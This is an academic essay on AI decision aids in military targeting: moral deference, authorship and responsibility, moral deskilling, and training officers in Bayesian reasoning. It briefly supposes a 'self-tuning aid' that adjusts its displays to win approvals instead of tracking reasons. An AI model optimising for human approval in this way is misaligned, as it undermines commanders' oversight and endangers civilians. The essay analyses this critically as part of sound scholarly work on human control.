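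In targeting, the lack of understanding creates a practical problem. A commander who knows only that the aid marked nine deaths "not excessive" can't tell whether the verdict still holds when half the enemy unit leaves at noon. She has to consult the aid again each time the facts change, and she won't know which changes could alter the verdict.

Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that people sensibly ask a friend what is right when they suspect that their own interests are distorting their judgment. A commander who lost soldiers to a rocket that morning has a similar reason to doubt her sense of what is excessive. David Enoch's 2014 defence is more demanding, because on his view people sometimes ought to defer:

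1. A person ought to reduce the risk that she will wrong other people.
2. Deferring to a better moral judge sometimes reduces that risk.
3. So she sometimes ought to defer.

Enoch accepts that someone who defers may lack something valuable, such as understanding. But a person who insists on working out the answer herself, at a higher risk to others, is putting her own moral achievement before their safety. This is a good reply to Baril's doubt about Zagzebski's extension of epistemic authority to moral questions. Baril suggests that reaching moral beliefs through one's own understanding is an important part of living well. That may be so, but it doesn't justify a commander in exposing civilians to extra risk.

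Targeting causes trouble for the second step of Enoch's argument, which requires some assurance that the aid is the better moral judge. McGrath's difficulty applies fully here, since the best evidence available is the panel's agreement. An army that defers because of that evidence may be committing fewer wrongs, or it may be repeating the same wrongs more consistently.

The direction of the advice also matters. If the commander thinks a strike acceptable and the aid marks it "excessive", she can hold off without fully seeing why, and the people near the target are safer. If she thinks the strike excessive and the aid marks it "acceptable", deferring means killing people against her own conviction, on grounds she can't state. An army might therefore reasonably make "excessive" ratings harder to overrule than "acceptable" ones. But under that policy she may spare a rocket crew that goes on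 to kill people elsewhere.

The law requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage before they approve a strike. A commander who accepts an aid's verdict of "not excessive" without understanding the reasons for it has therefore abdicated, even if the verdict is correct. She can avoid this by using the aid as an adviser. Suppose it recommends against a strike because the building contains the only pharmacy in the district that stocks insulin. If she checks this, considers what losing the pharmacy would mean, and rejects the strike for that reason, the judgment is hers even though the aid identified the reason.

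Taking advice this way needs more time than accepting an answer. If she has 90 seconds and can't examine the grounds, approving the strike leaves proportionality to the aid. If she lets the nomination lapse, she at least relies on her own judgment that she doesn't yet know enough to kill anyone.

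## Whether commander, designers and machine share authorship

When a commander lets a nomination lapse because she can't examine it within 90 seconds, somebody else set that limit, and other people chose the cut-off, the labels and the rules she works under. Some writers conclude that a lethal decision of this kind has no single author.

### Agency between people and machines

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that when people work with AI, their capacity to decide and act arises partly from the interaction, so nobody can understand it by studying the person and the software separately. She calls this "distributed agency". On this view, armed forces are being too simple when they describe software as a tool that makes up for human weaknesses, as they often do. Bode draws on a school of sociology that uses "actant" for "whoever or whatever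 takes part in the process". She also denies that a machine's contribution is separate from people, because its design reflects its makers' choices.

Bode places ways of working on a spectrum from human agency to machine agency. Data overload, time pressure and excessive trust in automation push a headquarters towards the machine end. She thinks this shift may matter less when software processes data than when it nominates targets.

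Human and machine agency can both be high or both be low, although a single spectrum implies that more machine agency leaves less room for human agency. A commander with enough time might use a capable aid to argue against her first opinion, and think harder than she would have alone. When an officer approves a list unread and the aid's scores are random, the approval reflects no judgment by either the officer or the aid.

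### Agency across a life cycle

If designers' choices are part of the decision, a safeguard that covers only the final approval leaves a lot out. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, therefore consider human agency across a system's whole life cycle. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations that 49 specialists helped to write, divides that cycle into nine stages, from before development to review and retirement. It defines the exercise of human agency as the capacity to do three things:

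- understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the relevant context;
- deliberate and decide on suitable actions in time;
- act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

According to the project, limits set early help people make meaningful choices later. For example, a buyer could specify that an aid may nominate buildings as targets but never people.

*Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "life cycle". Engineers usually mean a sequence of phases, while lawyers and social scientists often mean a continuing interaction among people, institutions and technology. In either sense, many of the most consequential decisions come before anyone uses the system, starting with whether to have it at all.

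The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to the law of war. It recommends that lawyers treat the relationship between people and technology as "distributed and dynamic" instead of thinking of control as something a person has at a fixed point. The relationship begins with the choice to invest in one system over another. In the essay's example, an aid looks for threats in how people walk. If its developers left disabled people out of the training data, it may flag a civilian with an unusual gait, and an officer who shares the developers' assumptions is unlikely to notice.

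Accounts of "distributed agency" help an investigator find the people whose choices mattered, but they don't establish that those people authored the strike. The term can mean that many things shaped the outcome, that several people shared an intention, or that a group was itself an agent.

When the commander bombs the weapons store across from the market, the causes include her approval, her staff's advice, the engineer's cut-off and the aid's score. They may also include a cloud that hid the bridge from a satellite. The cloud influenced the outcome but made no judgement, so influence alone cannot make something an author.

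### Sharing an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells John Searle's example of people in a park who run to a shelter because it has started to rain. In another version, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle attributes the difference to what they intend.

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of the intentions of individuals. His example is two people who intend to travel to Boston together. They share that intention if:

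1. Each intends that they travel together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention only if the other does, other things being equal.
5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

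A commander and her intelligence officer can meet most of these conditions. For example, he promises new footage by noon so that she can decide by one, and she waits if the drone is late. The fourth is doubtful, because he would stop if she cancelled the strike, but she would probably give his work to somebody else if he withdrew. This doesn't prove that they lack a shared intention, since Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, an earlier draft (Bratman 2008), covers only small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as a duet. It excludes an orchestra with a conductor, which a headquarters resembles more closely.

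The engineer who set the cut-off a year ago is much further from sharing the commander's intention. He has never heard of the weapons store and can't respond to her plans. He resembles a physics student in the encyclopedia entry, who takes government money meant to win the space race but cares only about a career. An engineer who works in the headquarters and resets the cut-off each night at the commander's request would be a better candidate for sharing her intention.

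An aid that only scores sites has no plan of its own to coordinate with anyone else's. Software that revises its proposals when the commander changes hers comes closer to what Bratman describes. He identifies intentions largely by their role in planning, so his theory doesn't obviously exclude such software.

Even a shared intention would not establish shared authorship. On Bratman's account, people can act together for different reasons. A targeting officer may fully intend that the headquarters carry out the strike, because that is his job, without having considered whether it should.

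### A headquarters as an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the view that some organised groups are agents in their own right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act on both. His argument for counting some groups as agents runs:

1. We can't make sense of the behaviour of certain organised groups without treating them as agents.
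2. If we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to think that these groups really are agents.

List's examples of group agents are firms and states, and an army also seems to qualify. But people don't form a group agent just by acting together. When workers go on strike, List says, the agents are still the individual workers. Similarly, a commander and a contractor don't become one agent just by contributing to the same attack. The contractor's firm is probably a separate agent with its own goals, such as selling the next version of the aid.

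A group agent can reach a judgment that most of its members reject, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three officers must decide whether to strike a building, and each would do so only if it is a weapons store and the civilian harm would be acceptable:

| | Weapons store? | Harm acceptable? | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer 2 | Yes | No | No |
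| Officer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a headquarters of three officers votes separately on two questions and strikes when the majority answers yes to both, it can bomb a building that two of the three would have spared, because each of those two answered no to a different question. If that decision has an author, it is the headquarters. This is the strongest case for an author that is not an individual, but targeting seldom works this way, because staffs and boards normally advise one commander, who decides.

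If the aid's label replaced one officer's vote on whether the building is a weapons store, software would be part of how the headquarters forms its view. PhilEvents' *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* announced a workshop whose questions included whether AI systems can be members of group agents. Showing that the software is a member would take further argument, because the voting rule is also part of how the headquarters forms its view, and nobody would call the rule a member.

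### Whether the aid can be an author

An aid that records "probably a weapons store" has something like a belief. The self-tuning aid from an earlier example, which keeps the displays that get approvals, also has something like a goal. It might therefore meet List's conditions for agency, if we read them loosely. List adds that a moral agent must meet more demanding conditions, and that some weaker AI systems are best viewed as advanced tools.

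The self-tuning aid influences the decision but is not an author of it, because it responds to what officers approve and not to the reasons for or against killing anyone. A system that weighed the rockets against the people at the market, and would have advised waiting if the market had been full, would be much closer to authorship. We might reasonably call it the author of its recommendation, though the strike would still need the commander's decision.

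### The weapons store traced back

Suppose an investigator traces the strike on the weapons store back through the people who settled something beforehand:

| Person | What the person settled | What the person did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The aid drops sites that score below 60 | Which sites that would remove |
| Analyst | Which old photographs to label "weapons store" for training | Which buildings the aid would later compare with them |
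| General | Under the rules of engagement, a commander may strike a weapons store on her own authority if she expects no more than three civilian deaths | That this store faces a market |
| Commander | This building, tonight | How the others made their choices |

In choosing the cut-off, the engineer sets the balance between missing military sites and nominating harmless ones. Suppose 20 of the 400 sites are really military. With a cut-off of 60, the aid keeps 12 sites, of which nine are military, so it misses 11 military sites and nominates three harmless ones. With a cut-off of 50, it keeps 30, of which 15 are military, so it misses only five but nominates 15 harmless ones. The bridge scored 57, so it would have reached the commander under the lower cut-off.

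Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro argues that an armed force should settle this balance in advance, in line with its doctrine and rules of engagement. His example is a white van that might carry explosives or a family. He doubts that an officer under fire can decide consistently how much risk of either error to accept. He wants people to set the balance when they design the system and watch for signs that it is failing, instead of relying on them to override single decisions. His argument is persuasive about the cut-off but less so about the market, because the score measures only how likely a site is to be military.

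The analyst's choice is harder to see. Lacking better evidence, he labelled some sheds as weapons stores because lorries unloaded there at night. The label on the commander's screen now partly means "lorries unload here at night", and lorries also unload at night at many bakeries. The analyst authored a rule about what counts as a weapons store, though he may never have thought of it as a rule.

The general decided how much to leave to subordinates, so she is the author of a permission to strike, not of the decision to strike. Legislators may set a maximum sentence of ten years for burglary, but a judge who gives a burglar four years is the author of that sentence. In the same way, the commander can be the sole author of the decision to hit this building tonight, even though other people wrote the policies that brought that decision to her.

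The view that lethal decisions have no single author is right about the whole chain, because the chain contains several decisions. It doesn't follow that the last decision has several authors. That decision would have more than one author if, for example, the commander and a deputy with equal authority worked through the case for the strike together.

People earlier in the chain can also ratify a setting without judging it themselves, as the engineer did if he kept 60 only because it was the software's default. If the vendor had picked 60 only because it was a round number, nobody weighed the sites it would miss against the harmless ones it would flag.

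The earlier choices can also leave the last person nothing to judge. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a ship's defences engaging 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve, which gives her five milliseconds for each. No human authors any particular shot, though the people who set the rules do author a policy.

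### Whether anybody is left to answer

One objection to shared authorship is that it leaves nobody to answer for a death. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. AIhub describes it as the tendency for responsibility to be spread across so many people that no individual seems accountable. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but no one fully is.

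Simpson says that some person or institution is always responsible, but that nobody may deserve blame. For example, an army might test an aid properly and use it within its limits, and the aid could still misidentify a civilian. He thinks that aids move responsibility from commanders to the people who authorise and regulate the aids, so a commander who follows her guidance is not to blame for the results.

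His strongest case is a recommendation so unexpected that the commander can judge it only by the aid's general record. But he goes too far in extending the conclusion to ordinary recommendations. The commander in the example can see the market in the photograph, and the people who approved the aid could not have considered the market for her.

List responds to responsibility gaps by arguing that some groups can themselves be responsible. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that this responsibility doesn't reduce to that of the members, so an army might be responsible for a strike even when no officer's share accounts for it. He also suggests that regulators could require someone to accept liability for an autonomous system in advance. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that such agreements fill a gap only by applying rules about group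 responsibility that are already justified independently. An agreement can settle who compensates the people harmed by a strike, but it can't by itself make the army deserve blame.

### The last human as a crumple zone

The opposite worry is that the commander will take the blame for what others decided. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person in such a system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

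One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Airbus had begun replacing that type of speed sensor but had not yet reached this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish observes that aviation has spread control among people and machines, while US rules still make the pilot "directly responsible".

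Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and that by the time the story broke, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

A targeting log could easily create a crumple zone, where the commander takes the blame for other people's choices. It records her name beside the approval but may not show who set the cut-off or labelled the training data, so hers is the first name an investigator finds. Dorsey and colleagues recommend keeping records from the planning phase onwards, so that people can trace decisions made during design as well as use. If the records showed who chose the cut-off of 60 and why, the engineer would have to answer for that choice, and the commander could cite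 it when explaining her approval.

### Sharing without fractions

Both worries are more persuasive if we assume that responsibility is a fixed amount divided among people. If it were, each additional person would leave less for the others, and any blame the commander took would reduce the engineer's.

Courts sometimes divide blame by percentage. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) gives the example of a US judge who assigned 67 per cent of the blame for an oil spill to BP and most of the rest to a contractor. Fractions make sense for compensation, because the payments have to add up to the loss, but they make less sense for authorship. If four people each had 25 per cent of the authorship of the strike on the weapons store, discovering a fifth equal contributor would cut their shares to 20 per cent, although nothing they had done or thought would have changed.

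The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that one person's degree of responsibility doesn't fall merely because somebody else is responsible too. So the engineer can be wholly the author of a careless cut-off even when the commander is wholly the author of a careless strike.

Other people can still reduce the commander's responsibility by changing what she knows or is able to do. If a designer crops the clinic on Mill Road out of the image, she has the same excuse as if smoke had hidden it. Authorship depends on what each person judged, even though neither the label nor the approval would have destroyed the store without the other. Someone could object that each person therefore caused only part of the result, which may affect how responsible they are for the damage.

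Dropping the fractions doesn't close every gap. Suppose the engineer, the analyst and the general each accept a 5 per cent chance that their own choice will lead to a wrongful strike. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one choice does so is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14), and nobody has judged whether that combined risk is acceptable. Whoever authorises the aid is best placed to make that judgment, but needs information from the people who use it. In notes for UN talks in Geneva, Bode (2026) recommends channels through which users can question a system's outputs and report problems to the people who built it. A commander who keeps finding bakeries labelled as weapons stores could then get the analyst to change the labels.

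## Whether habitual approval erodes moral skill

A commander can get the label "weapons store" corrected only if she notices that it keeps appearing on bakeries. She may spot the bakeries easily in her first week but have stopped looking by her thousandth approval. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) called this danger "moral deskilling", the loss of practised moral judgment through lack of use. She borrowed the term from studies of factory work, where automatic tools had made machinists' skills less valuable. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) is also less concerned with any single violation of the law of war than with the slow loss of virtues that soldiers learn by repetition on the job.

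### Vallor's argument

Applied to targeting, the argument runs:

1. Judging well when and how to use lethal force is a moral skill.
2. People acquire and keep such a skill only by practising it and getting feedback on their successes and mistakes.
3. When software makes these judgments and officers approve them, the officers lose most of that practice.
4. So those officers will lose the skill, or never acquire it.

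Vallor wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but one of her examples is a targeting aid. Researchers at the US Military Academy at West Point had built an algorithm to prioritise targets in a terrorist network, and it tended to rank mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. Vallor imagines officers relying on such software to decide whom to target and whether to kill or capture them, and asks what moral skills the officers would still exercise in their work.

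Supervising the software does not solve the problem. She argues that supervisors are fit to overrule a decision only if they have learned to make decisions of that kind themselves. The first officers to use an aid learned to judge targets before they had it, but their successors may never have learned to.

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, draw a comparison with the US Naval Academy, which stopped requiring midshipmen to learn navigation by the stars. It later brought the course back, partly because the skill helps sailors recognise when satellite navigation is malfunctioning. Similarly, an officer who has not weighed a strike herself for years might fail to notice that a targeting aid has begun to nominate unlawful targets.

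French and Lindsay also compare virtues to muscles, which weaken without exercise. That comparison supports the word "keep" in step 2, but some skills, such as riding a bicycle, survive for decades without practice. The argument is stronger for new officers who never learn to judge strikes.

Step 3 depends on how officers approve sites. An officer who examines each dossier still gets practice, even if she approves every site. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, see the danger in "the habituation of unreflective acceptance". They add that someone who routinely ignores tools that could improve her decisions may lack prudence.

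### Practical wisdom

The first two steps come from Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. He called the ability to see what a particular situation requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. In Vallor's example, a beginner at honesty copies honest people, but learns with practice whom to tell the truth, when, and how. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, contrast practical wisdom with *techne*, the technical skill of making something by fixed rules.

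To apply a rule such as "spare civilians where possible", an officer has to notice the queue outside a weapons store and realise that somebody may have started handing out food there. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, discuss "naked soldier" cases, in which a lawful target turns out to be bathing or enjoying the sun. Software may correctly identify him as an enemy soldier but miss the reason someone might have for holding fire. Wood and Rebera doubt that AI can be sensitive to such reasons, but Vallor's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Even if machines one day judge the use of force better than people do, she thinks an army whose members have lost that skill has lost something valuable.

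Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, finds that many ancient Greek discussions compared a virtuous person's moral knowledge to an expert's practical knowledge. Vallor treats moral skill as necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since a skilled person may fail to use her skill or use it for the wrong reasons. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Aristotle never showed that virtue rests on a separate layer of moral skills. But he accepts that the objection makes little difference to the worry about deskilling, because Aristotle thought people acquire both virtues and skills by habit.

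A more basic objection is that people might learn moral judgment by thinking and reading, without practice. ANU's *TWCF Project Description* raises this possibility and answers that moral judgment probably requires sensitivity to morally relevant features, which people are unlikely to have without relevant experience. An officer could learn from a book that queues matter, but recognising one in a grainy photograph probably takes practice.

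### A thousand approvals

Earlier sections covered whether an officer judges the strikes in front of her on a given day. She might meet every condition that day but, over the following year, lose the ability to meet them.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 nominations are unsound. An officer who catches 80 per cent of the unsound ones approves 960 nominations, 10 of them unsound. If she later catches only 30 per cent, she approves 985, 35 of them unsound. Her approval rate has risen from 96 to 98.5 per cent, which her headquarters could easily mistake for an improvement in the aid.

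This decline doesn't necessarily end her authorship, since an author can judge badly. But if she no longer thinks to look for clinics, she has lost some of her capacity to recognise reasons, and authorship requires her to use that capacity. The ratification test could detect this loss as a weaker response to decisive facts, if the army repeated the test after her first week.

When someone lacks an ability at the moment of acting, philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. (This differs from the "tracing" condition for meaningful human control.) A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. He could have foreseen the danger when he started drinking, whereas an officer whose skill declines may have had no such moment. If her rate of catching unsound nominations fell evenly from 80 to 30 per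 cent over 1,000 approvals, each approval lowered it by a twentieth of a percentage point.

The officer would be easier to blame if her headquarters had warned her and set aside an hour a week for judging dossiers without the aid, and she had skipped it. If instead her superiors set a pace that left no time to read the dossiers, they are mainly responsible. An army can see the pattern across hundreds of officers, and philosophers have been warning about it since 2013. Hovd also thinks deskilling is most likely to come from changes in what military institutions can do, and less from individuals failing to develop the right character.

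Wood and Rebera hold that a superior should take a decision away from a subordinate who lacks the judgment to make it. A superior who left the decision with an officer he knew had stopped reading would therefore share responsibility for the result. But holding him responsible, or tracing the officer's responsibility to her earlier choices, does not make her the author of the decision. She may be responsible for a strike she never judged, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he never decided to cause.

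### Evidence on skill after using AI

The best experimental evidence comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group practised with a chatbot, GPT-5, that would give the answers on request, and the other practised without it. Both groups then attempted three more problems without AI:

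| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without prior AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without prior AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect because it excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could copy the chatbot's answers to avoid exclusion. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

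How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same share as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways.

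Other studies suggest something similar. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone, and people requested it more often when it cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI-era practice tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users whom the researchers could link to the rosters of elite contests. The study suggests that those contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

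Endoscopy is a closer parallel to targeting, since endoscopists also search a screen for something important that they may overlook. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 multicentre study that raised the possibility that endoscopists lose skill after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period might explain its findings.

All these studies measure technical or perceptual skill, and none tests moral judgment. Sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiments also lasted about 15 minutes, and the tests followed immediately. That is too short to wear away a skill that took years to build, so the results may reflect lost practice and less willingness to make an effort. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against concluding that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments measure learning in small groups, while records of everyday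 AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. A targeting log has the same weakness, because it records thousands of approvals but doesn't show how the officer would judge a site alone.

People can also miss errors without having lost any skill. French and Lindsay describe a flight-simulator study in which participants with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, compared with 97 per cent for participants without one. Switching off the aid might end this inattention at once, but it would not restore a decayed skill.

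A direct test of whether habitual approval erodes moral skill could start by having 200 officers judge target dossiers, some of which show a clinic or a queue of civilians, without a decision aid. Half the officers would then work with the aid for six months while the other half judged similar sites unaided, and everyone would repeat the first test. Suppose a visible clinic at first reduced approvals by 70 percentage points in both groups. If it later reduced them by only 40 points among officers who had used the aid, and still by 70 among the others, the aid would be the likely cause.

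### Whether war teaches moral judgment

Hovd doubts that war was ever a good place to learn moral skill. He argues that if soldiers could learn military virtue only in war, most would experience war too rarely to form a habit, so they must draw on moral abilities they already had. He also thinks civilian control of armed forces would be hard to justify if civilians had no access to the standards for judging those forces.

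Both Hovd and Vallor discuss Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai and a nearby hamlet. Thompson tried to stop the massacre and landed his helicopter between advancing troops and fleeing villagers. Vallor treats his conduct as a model of military virtue. Hovd points to Thompson's life before the army, including the Boy Scouts, his church and a family in Georgia that denounced racism.

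One biography can't show how much Thompson's military experience contributed. Unlike the commander, he also saw the killing for himself. The same upbringing would not help an officer whose screen didn't show the villagers.

Hovd's point about scarce experience applies better to infantry than to targeting officers, who may judge dozens of sites a day. These officers get plenty of practice but poor feedback. An officer may never learn who was inside a building, let alone whether the harm to civilians was excessive. Years of unaided targeting might have made her quicker and more confident without making her wiser. If so, an aid takes away less than step 3 implies. Vallor answers a related objection, that soldiers have always had to make snap judgments, by saying that moral expertise allows people to judge well at speed. That is plausible for officers who acquired the expertise somewhere, but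 it doesn't show that targeting teaches it.

### Other skills and freed attention

Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, accepts that technology can also build moral skills, but thinks market and cultural forces do not currently favour this. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues still matter in modern war, citing the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. The pilots' performance is encouraging evidence about fighting at a distance, but a pilot steering a drone towards a person exercises more judgment than someone approving names on a list.

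A more ambitious reply is that software frees people for harder questions. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, says that AI could ideally leave users more time for choices such as how to comply with the law of war, but warns that people may hand over too much of their judgment. In one of her examples, US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because the computer handles the take-off more safely. Nobody is wronged if pilots forget how to launch by hand, but civilians near a target have a stronger claim that the commander should remain able to consider them.

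Wood and Rebera develop this reply by treating judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. They would have a commander avoid opaque software by default and delegate to it only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making her critical decisions. A commander who has delegated something should end the day with almost no judgment left, and if she has plenty, she delegated too much. This rule would preserve much of her practice, but it would leave her with little in reserve if a new target appeared that night.

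The rule also relies on the officer knowing her own limits. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learn what they are capable of partly by struggling with problems alone. An officer who seldom works without the aid may therefore misjudge her ability, and the more skill she has lost, the less reason she has to trust her own assessment.

Wood and Rebera also admit that commanders may always delegate the same task first and so lose that skill. They know of no sure remedy, but hope that attention to character will lead officers to replace lost technical skills with humanistic ones. In targeting, the first task delegated might be searching photographs for whatever surrounds a site. Officers use this seemingly technical task to find the clinic or the queue of people that they are then supposed to weigh.

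Whether commanders use their freed attention for harder judgments also depends on what the army does with the extra time. If an aid saves a commander eight hours of searching, she could spend 40 minutes on each of twelve sites, or her headquarters could send her 320 sites to review at 90 seconds each.

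## Building judgment instead of steering choice

A commander who has 40 minutes for each site still needs the skill to use them well. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, define a "boost" as an intervention that builds people's competence to make their own choices. One of their examples is a course that taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in separate drawers. It improved the owners' finances more than a standard accounting course did.

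Boosts build a person's abilities, whereas nudges change behaviour and leave abilities as they were. Boosts also need the person's cooperation. A default works on people who never notice it, but people have to pay attention to learn the two-drawer rule. The effect of a boost can last after the boost ends, while people tend to go back to their old behaviour once a nudge is gone.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff treat a boost as an offer that a person may decline, but an army can order its officers to attend a course. A commander has little right to refuse, because her judgment protects other people, though she still has to do the learning herself.

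### What "95 per cent accurate" hides

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. Its sensitivity is 95 per cent, so it flags 95 of the fighters. Its specificity is also 95 per cent, so it correctly passes over 95 per cent of everyone else. A contractor could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 people correctly. A commander who hears this may assume that a flagged person is 95 per cent likely to be a fighter. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a very different answer:

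P(fighter | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

Few people can do that in their heads. It becomes much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one population:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Others | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 people flagged, 95 (about 16 per cent) are fighters. The classifier wrongly flags only a small share of civilians, but there are 99 civilians for every fighter, so it flags more civilians than fighters.

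A commander who can build this table can also change its numbers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were fighters, 68 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. The figure reaches 95 per cent only if half the people screened are fighters. She can also work out how much a second source would help. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first source's, it will also flag about 90 of the 95 fighters and 25 of the 495 others, so 78 per cent of the people flagged by both sources will be fighters.

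In a war, she will rarely know how many fighters there are. If there are between 50 and 300, then between 9 and 37 per cent of flagged people are fighters, so even at the higher figure most are not. She can't work out from this how sure she must be before she kills someone, but it does stop her from overestimating how sure she is.

### Whether the skill lasts

Natural frequencies help people solve Bayesian reasoning problems even without training, but most still fail. About 4 per cent solve them when given probabilities, and about 24 per cent when given natural frequencies (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*). Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018, *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*) found that many people translated the counts back into probabilities before calculating.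 In a study of 342 students, Chapman and Liu (2009, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*) found that the format mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

Training produces larger gains. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could work out from probabilities what a positive mammogram meant, and that 87 per cent could after learning to convert them into natural frequencies. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, tested 577 medical students before and after a one-hour course:

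| Format of the problem | Correct before the course | Correct after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 36% | 64% |
| Natural frequencies | 68% | 89% |

These figures suggest that an army should both print the counts on the screen and train its officers to work them out. But each format had a different problem, one about a choir and the other about poisonous mushrooms, so one problem may have been easier. The students also repeated the two problems right after the course.

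Evidence on how long the skill lasts is mixed. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite a computer tutorial whose users had lost none of the skill after 15 weeks. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* describes a 2002 experiment in which students who had practised with diagrams of natural frequencies were almost three times as accurate two months later as those who had learned the formula.

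A newer randomised trial is less encouraging. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation*, showed 231 South Korean students a 15-minute video on either natural frequencies or the formula. Immediately afterwards, accuracy was 87 per cent with natural frequencies and 86 per cent with the formula. A month later it was 72 and 68 per cent, close to the 69 per cent the students averaged before the training, though the questions were different. Natural frequencies kept an advantage among students who had never studied the subject, at 75 per cent against 59. Officers given similar training would probably need refresher courses.

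*Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) acknowledges that very few studies have measured long-term effects and that few have shown effects outside the laboratory. In one trial it describes, patients with chronic pain either used an interactive simulation of the harms of opioids or read a fact sheet. Nine months later, those who had used the simulation were more likely to have reduced or stopped their opioid use. Herzog and Hertwig also caution that doctors who learn a simple decision rule in a classroom may not use it in practice. A commander might likewise learn to build the table and then forget to on a busy night.

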